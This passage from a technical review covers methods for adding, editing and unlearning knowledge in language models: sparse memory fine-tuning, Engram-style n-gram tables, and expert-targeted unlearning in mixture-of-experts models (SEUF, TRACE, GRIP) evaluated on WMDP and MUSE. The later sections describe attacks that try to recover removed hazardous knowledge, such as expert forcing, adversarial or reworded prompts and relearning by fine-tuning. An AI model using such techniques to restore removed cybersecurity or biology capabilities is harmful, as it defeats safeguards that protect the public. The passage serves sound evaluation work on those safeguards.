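The model depends on retrieval whenever it needs a fact, but it does not always start a lookup when it should. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of the errors on PopQA that Feldman and colleagues examined came from fetching the wrong entry. The design is also untested at the size of current commercial models. Fine-tuning could cause problems too, because the stored keys are the model's own hidden states from the end of pretraining. Further training changes the queries but not the keys, and Feldman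 and colleagues leave open how to keep the two aligned.

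## Writing new facts into selected memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning teaches a model new facts by training the values of a few memory slots and freezing everything else. Lin and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to address catastrophic forgetting. Unlike memories that developers attach for editing, the slots in their model were trained during pretraining and already hold some of the model's knowledge. The method therefore has to find slots it can change without overwriting useful knowledge.

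### Choosing which slots to train

A single batch of text can read anywhere from a thousand to a million slots, and only some of them are specific to the new fact. To find these, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that search engines use to find the words that best characterise a document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that document and rare in others. Here slots take the place of words, and batches of text take the place of documents:

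score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × ln[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

In this formula, c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, and the sum is the batch's total number of reads. |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is how many of them read slot i at least once. The background consisted of 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a general pretraining corpus.

Suppose a batch makes 100,000 reads. Slot A receives 400 of them and appears in only 3 background batches, so its score is 0.004 × ln(1001/4), or about 0.022. Slot B receives 2,000 reads but appears in 950 background batches, so its score is 0.02 × ln(1001/951), or about 0.001. Although the batch reads slot B five times as often, slot A scores more than twenty times as high, because nearly all the background batches also read slot B.

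Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the batch through the model and count the reads of every slot.
2. Score the slots and select the t highest.
3. Compute the prediction error with all the slots that the model normally reads, but let the gradient change only the t selected values.

The keys stay frozen, so the update changes a slot's contents but not which inputs activate it. The background counts also stay fixed, and the developer can store them with the model. The method selects slots again for every batch, so it doesn't need labeled boundaries between subjects.

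### Learning a thousand facts

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. Before pretraining, they had replaced the feed-forward network in layer 12 with a memory layer of one million slots. The models used for full fine-tuning and LoRA had no memory layer but were pretrained on the same data.

The first test used 1,000 TriviaQA questions, rewritten as statements and taught to the model one at a time. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of a single statement, and t was 500. The sparse method learned more of the new facts than full fine-tuning or LoRA. Its F1 score on NaturalQuestions, which measures how far the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, fell by only 11%, against 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA. These falls are relative to the starting scores, which were only about 0.14 out of 1 for the models without a memory layer.

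The second test used longer texts. Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and split the Wikipedia pages that answer them into 1,824 passages. Each batch contained different synthetic rewrites of one passage, and they raised t to 10,000 because a passage holds more information than a single statement. Full fine-tuning and LoRA performed better on this more varied material and matched the sparse method on the target questions, but they still caused much more forgetting.

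The comparison is not quite like for like, because the sparse method used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as its optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW. AdamW adds momentum and weight decay, which can change a parameter even on a step when its gradient is zero, partly defeating the purpose of freezing it. The optimiser does not explain the whole advantage, though, because the sparse method still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW. With SGD, the sparse method exceeded 0.7 on the new facts. Full fine-tuning reached at most 0.65, by which point its NaturalQuestions score was 0.01, and LoRA reached 0.58 with a NaturalQuestions score of 0.09.

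A method can also appear to forget little because it has learned little. To check for this, Lin and colleagues varied the learning rates, the size of the LoRA matrices and the number of trainable slots, and plotted learning against forgetting for every run. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the sparse method gave the better trade-off throughout.

The memory layer alone does not protect the model from forgetting. Fine-tuning all of its parameters raised the loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for an untouched model without memory. The choice of slots also matters. Ranking them by their number of reads in the current batch, without the background term, gave similar learning at t = 500 but more forgetting. At t = 50, this simpler ranking led to clearly less learning and more forgetting.

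The background corpus determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA facts as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot considerably more, because the ranking no longer identified slots the model needs for other kinds of text. NaturalQuestions, which they also used to measure forgetting, worked about as well as DCLM as the background.

This protection is weaker for rare knowledge. TF-IDF spares slots that are read in many background batches, but a slot that stores one obscure fact may be read in few or none of them, so it looks safe to overwrite. Lin and colleagues suggest that fully preserving question-answering ability might require giving more weight to slots that any background question uses. A benchmark of a few thousand common questions would probably miss many of these losses.

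### How many slots hold one fact

Training on a statement can help the model answer a question only if the model reads at least one of the changed slots when it answers. Lin and colleagues used this to estimate how many slots a fact is spread across. They took the slots that the model reads on all the paraphrases of a fact, and kept those it also reads when it answers the question. This "core set", as they called it, typically contained 100 to 500 slots.

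They then looked for the smallest t with which the model could still learn the answer. Three of their examples give both figures:

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Smallest t that sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

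TF-IDF selects slots without using the question, but the slots it selects mostly fell at the same points in the text as the core set, often at the end of a name. This suggests that the ranking finds slots that matter for the fact, though the evidence is a visual comparison of a few sentences.

A fact's location in a memory layer is therefore a set of slots, whose size depends on whether the developer wants to write the fact or delete it. To write it, the developer only has to change enough slots for the model to favor the right answer, but deleting it means dealing with every slot from which the model could still recover it. In the swimmer example, even if all 25 trained slots belonged to the core set, the model would still read more than 450 others when answering the question. Some of these may carry information about the fact, and some probably help with any question that begins "How long".

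The core set can't separate the two, because it shows only which slots the model reads, not what they contain. It also depends on the wording, since a new paraphrase might lead the model to read slots it didn't read for any of the others. The analysis also doesn't measure how many slots different facts share. With t = 500, a thousand batches could change up to 500,000 slots, half of the table, if none overlapped. If many overlapped, deleting one fact would damage others.

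A developer who saved the old slot values could exactly undo a batch of facts added with this method by restoring them, provided that no later batch had changed the same slots. This would work because the rest of the model is frozen, so everything it learned from the batch is in the values that the batch changed. Restoring slot values would not fully undo a pretraining batch, because each one also updated the attention layers and the 21 ordinary feed-forward layers.

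### Adding memory to a finished model

Few released models have a memory layer, so Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried to add memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. In their first attempt, they replaced three feed-forward layers with new memory layers and trained these on general assistant conversations until the model recovered. When they then taught the model new facts, it learned quickly and lost less of its mathematical ability than it did with full fine-tuning. However, the paper reports these results as training curves without a table of final scores, and it doesn't include a comparison with LoRA.

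A month later the same team published a fuller comparison, in which Gupta and colleagues tested two ways of installing the memory in layers 6, 12 and 18:

- replacement: output = mem(x)
- additive: output = FFN(x) + α · mem(x), with α starting at 0.01

Each memory layer had 16,384 slots. Training began with 50,000 assistant replies, to give the new memory sensible contents, and continued with the 60,000 medical exam questions. In this second stage, each batch updated 512 slots per layer, or about 1.4 million parameters in all. LoRA updated 9 million parameters, and full fine-tuning updated 494 million.

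| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Replacement, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Replacement, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| Additive, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Additive, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Additive with trainable α, KL | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Additive with trainable α, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.5 | 24.5% |
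| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The additive version, using the KL rule instead of TF-IDF, gained 2.5 points on the medical questions and lost 0.4 points on trivia. LoRA gained 4.6 points on the medical questions and full fine-tuning gained 5.4, but both worsened trivia performance and perplexity much more.

Replacement was worse than LoRA on almost every measure. It replaces three pretrained feed-forward layers, with about 39 million parameters, with randomly initialised tables. Brief training on assistant replies is probably not enough to rebuild what those layers contributed, and the later sparse updates are too small to repair the loss. The additive version keeps the original layers, and because α is small, the model initially behaves almost exactly as before. Gupta and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as support for this explanation, but Lin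 and colleagues never overwrote a layer of a finished model, and their model had learned to use its memory throughout pretraining.

The version that works for unlearning therefore leaves all the old knowledge in the original layers, the same weakness that the memories attached for editing have.

The KL rule differs from TF-IDF in how it measures background use. TF-IDF counts the background batches that read a slot at least once, whereas the KL rule of Gupta and colleagues counts every read:

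score(i) = p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is the slot's share of the reads in the current batch, and q(i) is its share of the background reads, with one read added to every slot to avoid dividing by zero. The sum of these scores over all slots is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The two rules can rank the same slots in opposite orders. In the earlier example, slot B scored poorly under TF-IDF because 950 of the 1,000 background batches had read it. Suppose each of those batches read it only once out of 100,000 reads. Slot B's background share is tiny, so its KL score is about 0.15. Slot A, read once in each of 3 background batches, scores about 0.05, so the KL rule would choose slot B first. If the background batches had instead read slot B 2,000 times each, as the new batch does, its KL score would fall to about 0.001.

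In both additive versions, the model learned more medicine with the KL rule and retained more trivia with TF-IDF. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL rule keeps selecting the most heavily read slots, and that repeated updates disturb the facts already stored there. In the earlier paper, Goyal and colleagues used a cruder KL rule, which estimated q from the number of background batches in which each slot was read. They also found that neither method was always better. The model forgot less with TF-IDF when it learned TriviaQA facts, while KL was steadier on SimpleQA.

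The gain of 2.5 points is uncertain because, with 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 36% is about 1.5 points, although testing every method on the same questions makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable. TF-IDF, the rule from the original method, gained only 0.2 points in the basic additive version, so its retention there may be excellent only because it learned almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal levels of learning, and a gentler LoRA run might have gained 2.5 points with less forgetting than the one in the table. Nor did they separate the effect of the sparse updates from that of the assistant replies in the first stage.

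### Tables addressed by the words themselves

A memory layer finds its slots with a learned query, so a developer has to run the model to discover which slots it reads for a given sentence. Engram, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), looks up rows directly from the text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next now include similar tables.

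At each position in the text, an Engram layer does the following:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. Such short sequences are called n-grams.
2. It passes each n-gram through eight hash functions, fixed formulas that turn it into row numbers. This gives 16 rows, which together form a vector e.
3. It compares e with the model's current hidden state to compute a gate α between 0 and 1.
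4. It adds α · W_V · e to the hidden state, where W_V is a learned matrix.

Anyone who knows the hash functions can work out, without running the model, which rows it will read for a given phrase. But the rows depend on the wording rather than the fact. "Princess of Wales" always leads to the same rows, whatever the sentence says about her, while a description of the same person in other words leads to different rows.

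Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, used this exact addressing to store personal facts, such as the name of a user's doctor. DeepSeek had not released any trained Engram weights, so Li trained four small models, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters. To write a fact, Li changed the roughly 16 rows that the model looks up for the fact's trigger phrase, so that the model produces the right next word. In tests with 16 facts, the hidden states at all other positions in the sentence stayed exactly the same. Storing a typical user's facts raised the model's error on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.78 for a LoRA trained on the same facts. The LoRA was trained for 1,500 steps per fact, which may have made the damage unusually severe.

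Such precision means that a fact written once can't be recalled when a question ends in different words, so the developer has to anticipate rewordings. When Li also wrote the rewordings into the table, recall on them reached 96.9%. The model was also poor at combining stored facts. Given "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", if the question didn't end in the words of the second fact, it correctly answered where the doctor worked in only 12.9% of such cases. In a table crowded with 1,000 facts for one user, the model's first choice was correct only 35% of the time, which Li attributes to interference between rows trained together.

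Li keeps each user's rows in a separate file. When a request arrives, the server saves the original rows, inserts the user's, runs the model and puts the originals back. Deleting the file would remove everything the method had stored about that person, because none of it stays in the shared model. This works only for facts that someone deliberately added after pretraining.

Changing a fact that the model already knows is harder, since it may appear in many wordings and its n-grams may also serve other facts. Cai and colleagues tackled this in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with a large n-gram table. Their method has three steps:

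1. Have the model write several rewordings of the fact.
2. Find a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer for all of them when added to the table's output at the end of the subject's name.
3. Change the rows that these wordings read so that together they produce δ, by minimising ‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

In the last formula, A records which n-grams each wording uses, B holds the desired changes, and uⱼ, the jth row of U, is the change to the row for n-gram j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or frequent n-grams. If a wording uses one rare n-gram with penalty 1 and one common n-gram with penalty 9, the rare n-gram's row changes nine times as much as the common one's.

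After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. The score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Fine-tuning the rows that the model reads at the end of the subject's name in the original prompt did as well on the original prompts and unrelated facts, but reached only 59.1% on paraphrases. The edits above did better on paraphrases mostly because they covered more n-grams. For about 2% of the unseen paraphrases, the model read none of the rows changed for the fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

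These results are much better than those of most methods that edit ordinary layers, and they are consistent with the core-set analysis, since a reliable edit has to reach all the places the model reads for different wordings. Simpler tables also allow some control of this kind. *STEM* (2026) gives each word or word piece its own vector in a layer. Replacing the vector for "Spain" with the one for "Germany" made the model continue a prompt about Spain almost as if it had mentioned Germany. However, that swap would affect everything the model says about Spain, so it is much less precise than editing a single fact.

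### Deleting from a trained table

All of these experiments add or change facts. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have deleted a pretrained fact, or a hazardous subject such as the biology in WMDP, from a language model's memory table and then tested whether fine-tuning restores it.

A researcher could easily set up such a test by running the forget set through the model, ranking the slots by TF-IDF with the retain set as background, and setting the highest-ranked values to zero. It would be harder to decide how many slots to erase, because unselected slots may still hold traces of the fact and selected ones may be used for other text. Deeb and Roger's relearning test might also miss facts that remain in separate rows.

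DeepSeek's own experiment comes closest, though it switched off the whole table at once. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* reports that a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table, then kept only 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual benchmarks. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. This model clearly depends heavily on the table to recall facts. But it never ran without the table during training, so some of the drop may come from the disruption rather than lost knowledge.

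In the experiment, the remaining layers also still supported some factual recall, and they could have stored much more. An MoE model of the same total size, trained on the same data without a table, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7 for the Engram model. Facts therefore do not have to be stored in a table, and nothing in training prevents the other layers from learning them too.

Cai and colleagues ran a more selective test by switching off only the changes they had made for a given fact. On average, the model then preferred the original answer again, while switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect. This confirms that the new answer depends on the changed rows. The test can't show where the old answer is stored, because switching off a change also restores the original row.

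In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023) tested deletion from trained tables in image classifiers. The classifiers used a frozen image encoder followed by about a million key-value pairs. To make the model forget a class of images, the researchers ran examples of it through the model and recorded which pairs it selected. They then blocked either every pair selected for a sample of the images or only the pairs selected most often for the class, so that the model had to use others. Across four datasets, this worked about as well as or better than SCRUB, a leading method that retrains the model. It did little damage to the other classes and needed almost no computation.

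The architecture makes the task unusually easy because the values are the only place where the model can store what it learns about the labels. The encoder and the keys do not change while the classifier learns its classes, and the final step only averages the selected values. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can still recognise the visual features of a forgotten class, so someone with new labelled examples could probably teach the class again quickly.

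*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave every training image its own memory entry. A frozen encoder supplies the entry's key, and training adjusts its value. To classify a new image, the model retrieves the entries with the most similar keys and combines the predictions they lead to. Deleting an image's entry is meant to remove its influence without retraining.

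Here the rest of the classifier also learns from the images, so it could memorise some of them. To discourage this, Laguna and colleagues sometimes hide the image or its memory entry during training, and sometimes replace the entry with those of the image's neighbours. They report better results than methods that unlearn after training, judged partly by attacks that try to tell whether an image was in the training data. But they say the design encourages the separation without formally guaranteeing it.

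Language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that fetches a block of memory parameters suited to each document, so each block learns mainly from related documents. But every document also updates the shared parameters. These are meant to learn mostly common knowledge and leave rare facts to the memory, though they can still learn rare facts. For the memory to hold the only copy of a fact to be deleted, training would also have to keep the forget set from updating the shared parameters.

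## Unlearning inside the experts of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are already numbered compartments. Nobody assigns subjects to them, but training might sort them by subject. If it does, a developer could find the experts that deal with hacking, for example, and apply unlearning to those experts without any special pretraining.

This would work only if those experts did little else and held the model's only copy of the knowledge.

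### Whether experts specialise by subject

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) separates two meanings of specialisation. An expert may receive an unusually large share of the tokens on a subject, or its output may make words from that subject more likely. Under the paper's definition, a true domain expert should do both.

The clearest evidence for specialisation comes from *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which labels all 128 experts in one layer using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features people can interpret. The labels fall into eleven domains. Eight are subject areas, which cover 92 experts. The other 36 experts deal with text form (such as punctuation and document structure), language, or names and identifiers. But the experts overlap. In 19 of the 20 most similar pairs, both experts come from the same domain. One of these pairs covers JavaScript web programming,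 so unlearning JavaScript in one of the two experts would leave the other unchanged.

*RouterInterp* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of Mixtral, an early open MoE model, that measured how much of each expert's input came from each part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. The shares barely varied between experts, and routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* contrasts the idea that each expert handles one coherent domain with the idea that it handles many scattered, tiny ones. It also notes that the real domains might cut across the Pile's divisions, and the analysis would then miss them. Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer, so newer models with 64 to 256 smaller ones may well divide the work more finely.

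An expert can also be only partly specialised in a subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies individual neurons inside the experts that matter for exactly one domain. In every layer it examined, each domain's neurons were overrepresented in some experts. Suppose biology accounts for 10% of all such neurons in a layer but 25% of those in one expert. Biology is then enriched 2.5 times in that expert, but three quarters of the expert's single-domain neurons serve other domains.

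Results from one model may not hold for another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the routing of Hebrew and English text and found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model showed a preference for one language, versus about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

The most relevant evidence for unlearning is where the router sends the forget set's tokens. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ran the WMDP forget texts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts in each MoE layer and picks six of them per token. About six to nine experts per layer handled most of the tokens, but that adds up to well over a hundred experts across the whole model. An expert in a standard MoE model is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for knowledge of a subject, but it's unlikely to hold the only copy.

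### How unlearning shifts the router's choices

Zhuang and colleagues first applied four existing unlearning methods to two MoE models and two non-MoE models. They used gradient ascent (which trains the model to predict the forget set badly), gradient difference, NPO and RMU. The MoE models lost much more of their general ability than the others. In Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.9% to 29.5%, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.8% to 33.9%.

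Limiting which parameters could change did not help. Training only the experts brought the cybersecurity score to 25.4% and MMLU to 32.4%, and training only the routers brought them to 25.3% and 29.8%. In the routers-only case, the model's answers fell to chance level even though the experts were unchanged and still contained whatever knowledge they had before.

To see what was going wrong, Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts the model chose for the forget set during unlearning. The overlap with the original choices fell steadily. Their explanation runs as follows:

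1. Unlearning changes an expert or a router, which alters the hidden states that reach later layers.
2. The routers there choose different experts. This happens even if their own weights are frozen, because their input has changed.
3. The original experts no longer process the forget set, so they receive no gradient from it and their contents survive.
4. The newly chosen experts receive the gradient instead. They held little of the unwanted knowledge, but the model needs them for other things, so its general ability collapses.

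The forget loss falls throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the unlearning was going well.

### SEUF and the single expert

SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework) tries to keep the training on target. It first scores each expert by its average gate weight on the forget set:

sᵢ = average over the texts of (1/L) Σₜ gᵢ(xₜ)

where L is the number of tokens in a text and gᵢ(xₜ) is the weight that the router gives expert i for token t, or zero if it doesn't choose that expert. A sample of 100,000 tokens was enough to pick nearly the same experts as the full forget set. SEUF then selects the single highest-scoring expert in the whole model and freezes everything except that expert and its row in the router. To stop the router from abandoning the expert, it adds an anchor loss for that layer:

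L_anchor = Σᵢ (gᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the others. The full objective is L_forget + λ · L_retain + α · L_anchor, and the first two terms can come from any existing unlearning method.

The anchor loss pulls the selected expert's gate weight towards 1 rather than keeping the routing as it was. In one test, that weight averaged 0.211 before unlearning. The anchor also seems to matter less than the choice to train only one expert, which limits the damage the optimiser can do because all other experts are frozen. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the anchor by setting α to zero in an experiment with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model forgot just as completely, and MMLU was 54.4%, compared with 54.9% with the anchor.

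The selected expert and its router row make up 0.06% of the model, or about 9 million of Qwen1.5-MoE's 14.3 billion parameters. The results for that model are:

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Cyber, method alone | MMLU, method alone | WMDP-Cyber, with SEUF | MMLU, with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 33.9% | 29.9% | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
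| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 53.5% |

SEUF preserved much of the model's general ability without weakening the forgetting, though MMLU still fell at least five points short of the original 59.8%. The largest gain came on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real celebrities, where SEUF raised the MMLU score after RMU from 24.2% to 59.8%. In the larger Mixtral, SEUF changed 0.41% of the parameters and cut the cybersecurity score from 52.3% to 26.1%, while MMLU fell from 68.9% to 63.6%. ESFT, an expert-selection method that changed 14% of the parameters, did about as well on Mixtral.

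Control tests with a randomly chosen expert give mixed evidence on whether the selected expert is an address for the knowledge. In Qwen1.5-MoE, applying RMU to a random expert lowered the cybersecurity score only to 35.1%, compared with 25.4% for the selected one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the random expert gave slightly better forgetting (27.2% against 28.6%), but MMLU fell by about two more points. On RWKU, the selected expert was clearly better in both models. Choosing the right expert usually helps, but changing almost any part of the model can sometimes stop it from answering, as Lee and colleagues found with random value vectors.

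### One expert or many

Zhuang and colleagues concluded that unlearning worked best when applied to only one expert. When they applied it to the top six experts from different layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU dropped to 25.7%, compared with 51.0% for one expert at the same level of forgetting. Including the shared experts, which process every token, also seriously damaged the model.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, disagree. They argue that the forget set activates several experts strongly, so changing only one requires harsher training. They also point to a problem with the retain set. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so its gradient is

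−p_f · G_f + λ · p_r · G_r

where p_f and p_r are the fractions of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and G_f and G_r are the average gradients from those tokens. If an expert receives 30% of the forget tokens but only 3% of the retain tokens, the average retain gradient has a tenth of the weight of the forget gradient when λ is 1. Raising λ for the whole model would protect this expert but restrain others that already see plenty of retain data.

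Their method, TRACE, therefore selects all the experts with unusually high activity on the forget set and gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach them. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 58.2% on MMLU after TRACE and 49.2% after SEUF, compared with 59.5% originally. Both methods brought the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores close to chance. Selecting the experts accounted for most of TRACE's gain over SEUF on MMLU, since that step alone gave 57.3%. Ordinary gradient difference also performed about as well as TRACE when Xie and colleagues used retain texts from biology and cybersecurity instead of general Wikipedia articles, presumably because related texts reach the same experts.

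The two teams ranked the methods they both tested differently. ESFT scored higher than SEUF on general ability in both of the models that Xie and colleagues tested. In the earlier paper, it scored lower than SEUF or tied with it on the same models. These methods are sensitive to tuning, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better.

### How GRIP keeps the routing in place

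*GRIP* (Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation; Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes SEUF's approach in two ways. It lets all the experts learn, and it replaces the anchor loss with strict limits on how the routers may change.

If training adds u to an expert's row in the router matrix, the expert's score for a token with hidden state x changes by u · x. GRIP allows an update to an expert's row only if it meets these conditions for the retain tokens:

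- If the token originally used the expert, u · x = 0, so the score stays the same.
- If the token did not use the expert, u · x must be smaller than the gap between the expert's score and the lowest score among the chosen experts.

Consider a router with three experts that chooses two per token. The retain token is x = (1, 2), and the rows and scores are:

| Expert | Row | Score for x | Chosen? |
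|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | Yes |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | No |

Suppose unlearning proposes to change A's row by u = (−3, −1). Then u · x = −5, so A's score would fall to 0 and the router would choose B and C instead. GRIP subtracts the part of u that points along x:

u − (u · x / ‖x‖²) x = (−3, −1) − (−5/5)(1, 2) = (−2, 1)

The corrected update changes A's score by −2 + 2 = 0, so the score stays at 5. The update can still change the routing of other tokens. For example, it lowers A's score by 3 for a token with hidden state (2, 1).

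C's row can change more freely because its score only has to stay below B's, which is 2 points higher. Suppose the unlearning update would add (1, 1) to C's row, raising its score by 3 and putting it ahead of B. With a safety margin of 0.5, GRIP allows a rise of 1.5, so it subtracts 0.3 × (1, 2) from the update and adds (0.7, 0.4) instead. C's score rises to 3.5, and the router still chooses A and B. Their scores haven't changed, so the layer mixes their outputs with the same weights as before.

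In two dimensions, one retain token removes one of the two independent directions in which A's row can change. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main model in the experiments, hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and the retain tokens that use a given expert typically span only about 50 of them. That leaves nearly 2,000 independent directions in which that expert's row can change.

GRIP's guarantee depends on the hidden states of the retain tokens in the current batch, which drift as unlearning changes the earlier layers. Zhu and colleagues therefore also offer a version that runs unlearning without these checks and repairs the routers afterwards. It solves for a new router matrix whose scores on the new hidden states match the old router's scores on the old ones. The repair adds 21% to the training time, compared with 71% for checking every update.

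### Results on a 30-billion-parameter model

Zhu and colleagues tested GRIP with gradient difference, NPO, RMU and a method they call KL, which raises the error on the forget set while keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. They trained each combination to roughly the same level of forgetting so that they could compare the side effects.

Besides WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Zhu and colleagues used the news articles from MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation), a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. MUSE measures whether a model can continue a passage it was meant to forget word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. It also includes questions about related texts that the model should remember. Each table cell gives MMLU accuracy after unlearning cybersecurity,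 followed by the score out of 100 on the MUSE questions the model should still answer.

| Unlearning method | Alone | With SEUF | GRIP during training | GRIP repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 32% / 4.3 | 44% / 8.5 | 51% / 11.4 | 55% / 9.4 |
| KL | 35% / 21.3 | 49% / 37.6 | 58% / 42.7 | 59% / 41.8 |
| NPO | 48% / 12.6 | 53% / 35.1 | 62% / 41.6 | 59% / 41.2 |
| RMU | 35% / 14.2 | 58% / 35.1 | 65% / 40.5 | 66% / 39.2 |

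GRIP preserved more of the original model's MMLU score than SEUF in every case, and with RMU it came within about five points of that score, which was roughly 70%. Cybersecurity accuracy was between 24% and 29% in all the GRIP runs. The NPO row understates GRIP's advantage, because neither NPO alone nor NPO with SEUF could get cybersecurity accuracy below 33%.

The routing measurements fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared the sets of experts chosen for retain tokens before and after unlearning, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. RMU alone scored 0.43 out of 1, SEUF raised this to 0.89, and GRIP raised it to at least 0.96. Freezing the router weights reached only 0.57 and left MMLU at 32%, which supports the earlier explanation that routing shifts because the hidden states change. A stricter version of GRIP, which fixed every expert's score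 for every retain token, kept MMLU at 68% but removed much less of the targeted knowledge, leaving the cybersecurity score at 38%.

A model can score well on retained knowledge and still contain information from the copyrighted articles. On MUSE, RMU reduced both word-for-word recall and knowledge of the articles to almost zero. With KL and NPO, recall scores stayed at 14 to 19 and knowledge scores at 22 to 30, with or without GRIP. Every combination also failed the privacy test on the side of forgetting too much. The articles were less familiar to the unlearned models than they would be to a model retrained without them, which can itself reveal an attempt to remove them.

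Xie and colleagues used MUSE's *Harry Potter* collection with the same model. TRACE eliminated word-for-word recall and cut the knowledge score from 45.8 to 10.7. The model's score on related material it was meant to keep rose from 62.5 to 66.0, probably because it also trained on that material during unlearning.

### What the attacks recovered

If unlearning only routes questions away from the experts that can answer them, an attacker with the weights can route them back. Zhu and colleagues tested this with "expert forcing". For questions whose routing had shifted, they recorded which experts the original model used and made the unlearned model use the same ones.

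Without SEUF or GRIP, this raised cybersecurity accuracy from 26% to 37%. With SEUF it rose from 25% to 33%, and with GRIP only from 24% to 27%. Further comparisons suggest that GRIP needs both of its changes. When the strict routing limits were kept but only one expert learned, forcing recovered 7 points instead of 3. When all experts learned under SEUF's softer penalty, forcing also recovered 7 points, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 47%. This may explain why Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning more experts made things worse.

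The 11-point gain confirms that rerouting hides some knowledge, but it is smaller than we would expect if the bypassed experts were intact. If they had kept everything and still received familiar inputs, forcing the model to use them should have restored close to the original accuracy. Either unlearning had damaged those experts before the routing changed, or the hidden states reaching them had changed too much for them to work. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so a low score doesn't prove that an expert has lost its knowledge.

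Both teams also tried to recover the knowledge through prompts. Zhuang and colleagues optimised 400 adversarial prompts, for up to 5,000 steps each, against DeepSeek-V2-Lite after it had unlearned the RWKU celebrities, but did not recover the forgotten information. Zhu and colleagues put five example questions before each cybersecurity question, or rewrote the question as a poem. Accuracy rose to 33–34% with SEUF and to 28–29% with GRIP, which was close to the 27–28% of an ordinary model after unlearning.

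None of these attacks changes the weights. Jin and colleagues object that methods like SEUF use the experts only to decide where to unlearn, and still overwrite values inside experts that the delivered model keeps. Later training can change those values again. Neither the SEUF paper nor the GRIP paper includes a relearning test, and Jin and colleagues did not include either method in their comparison.

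They did, however, run a similar control, which applied RMU only to the feed-forward networks of the experts in a few early layers and froze everything else, including the routers. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

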